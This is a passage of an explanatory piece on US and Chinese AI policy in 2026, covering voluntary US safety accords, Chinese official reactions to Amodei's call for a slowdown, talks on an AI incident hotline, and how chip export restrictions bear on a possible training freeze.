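Neither government has endorsed a freeze. The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain the AI boom, according to CNA. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In late September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump has dismissed those calling for a slowdown as "negative forces".

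China's official safety framework warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, the danger Amodei's waiting period addresses. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Hot Air, which reports both reactions, adds that researchers from ByteDance and leading Chinese universities had just published a road map towards recursive self-improvement.

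The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei's November essay welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a Chinese state visit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement commits either country to a limit on training.

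Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions could preserve the American lead and so give American developers more time for safety work. But if both countries then froze development, the restrictions would have left China further behind, and the side that is behind gains least from keeping to a freeze. A treaty would probably have to offer China something in return, such as secure access to the trusted model or a share in controlling the chips that run it.
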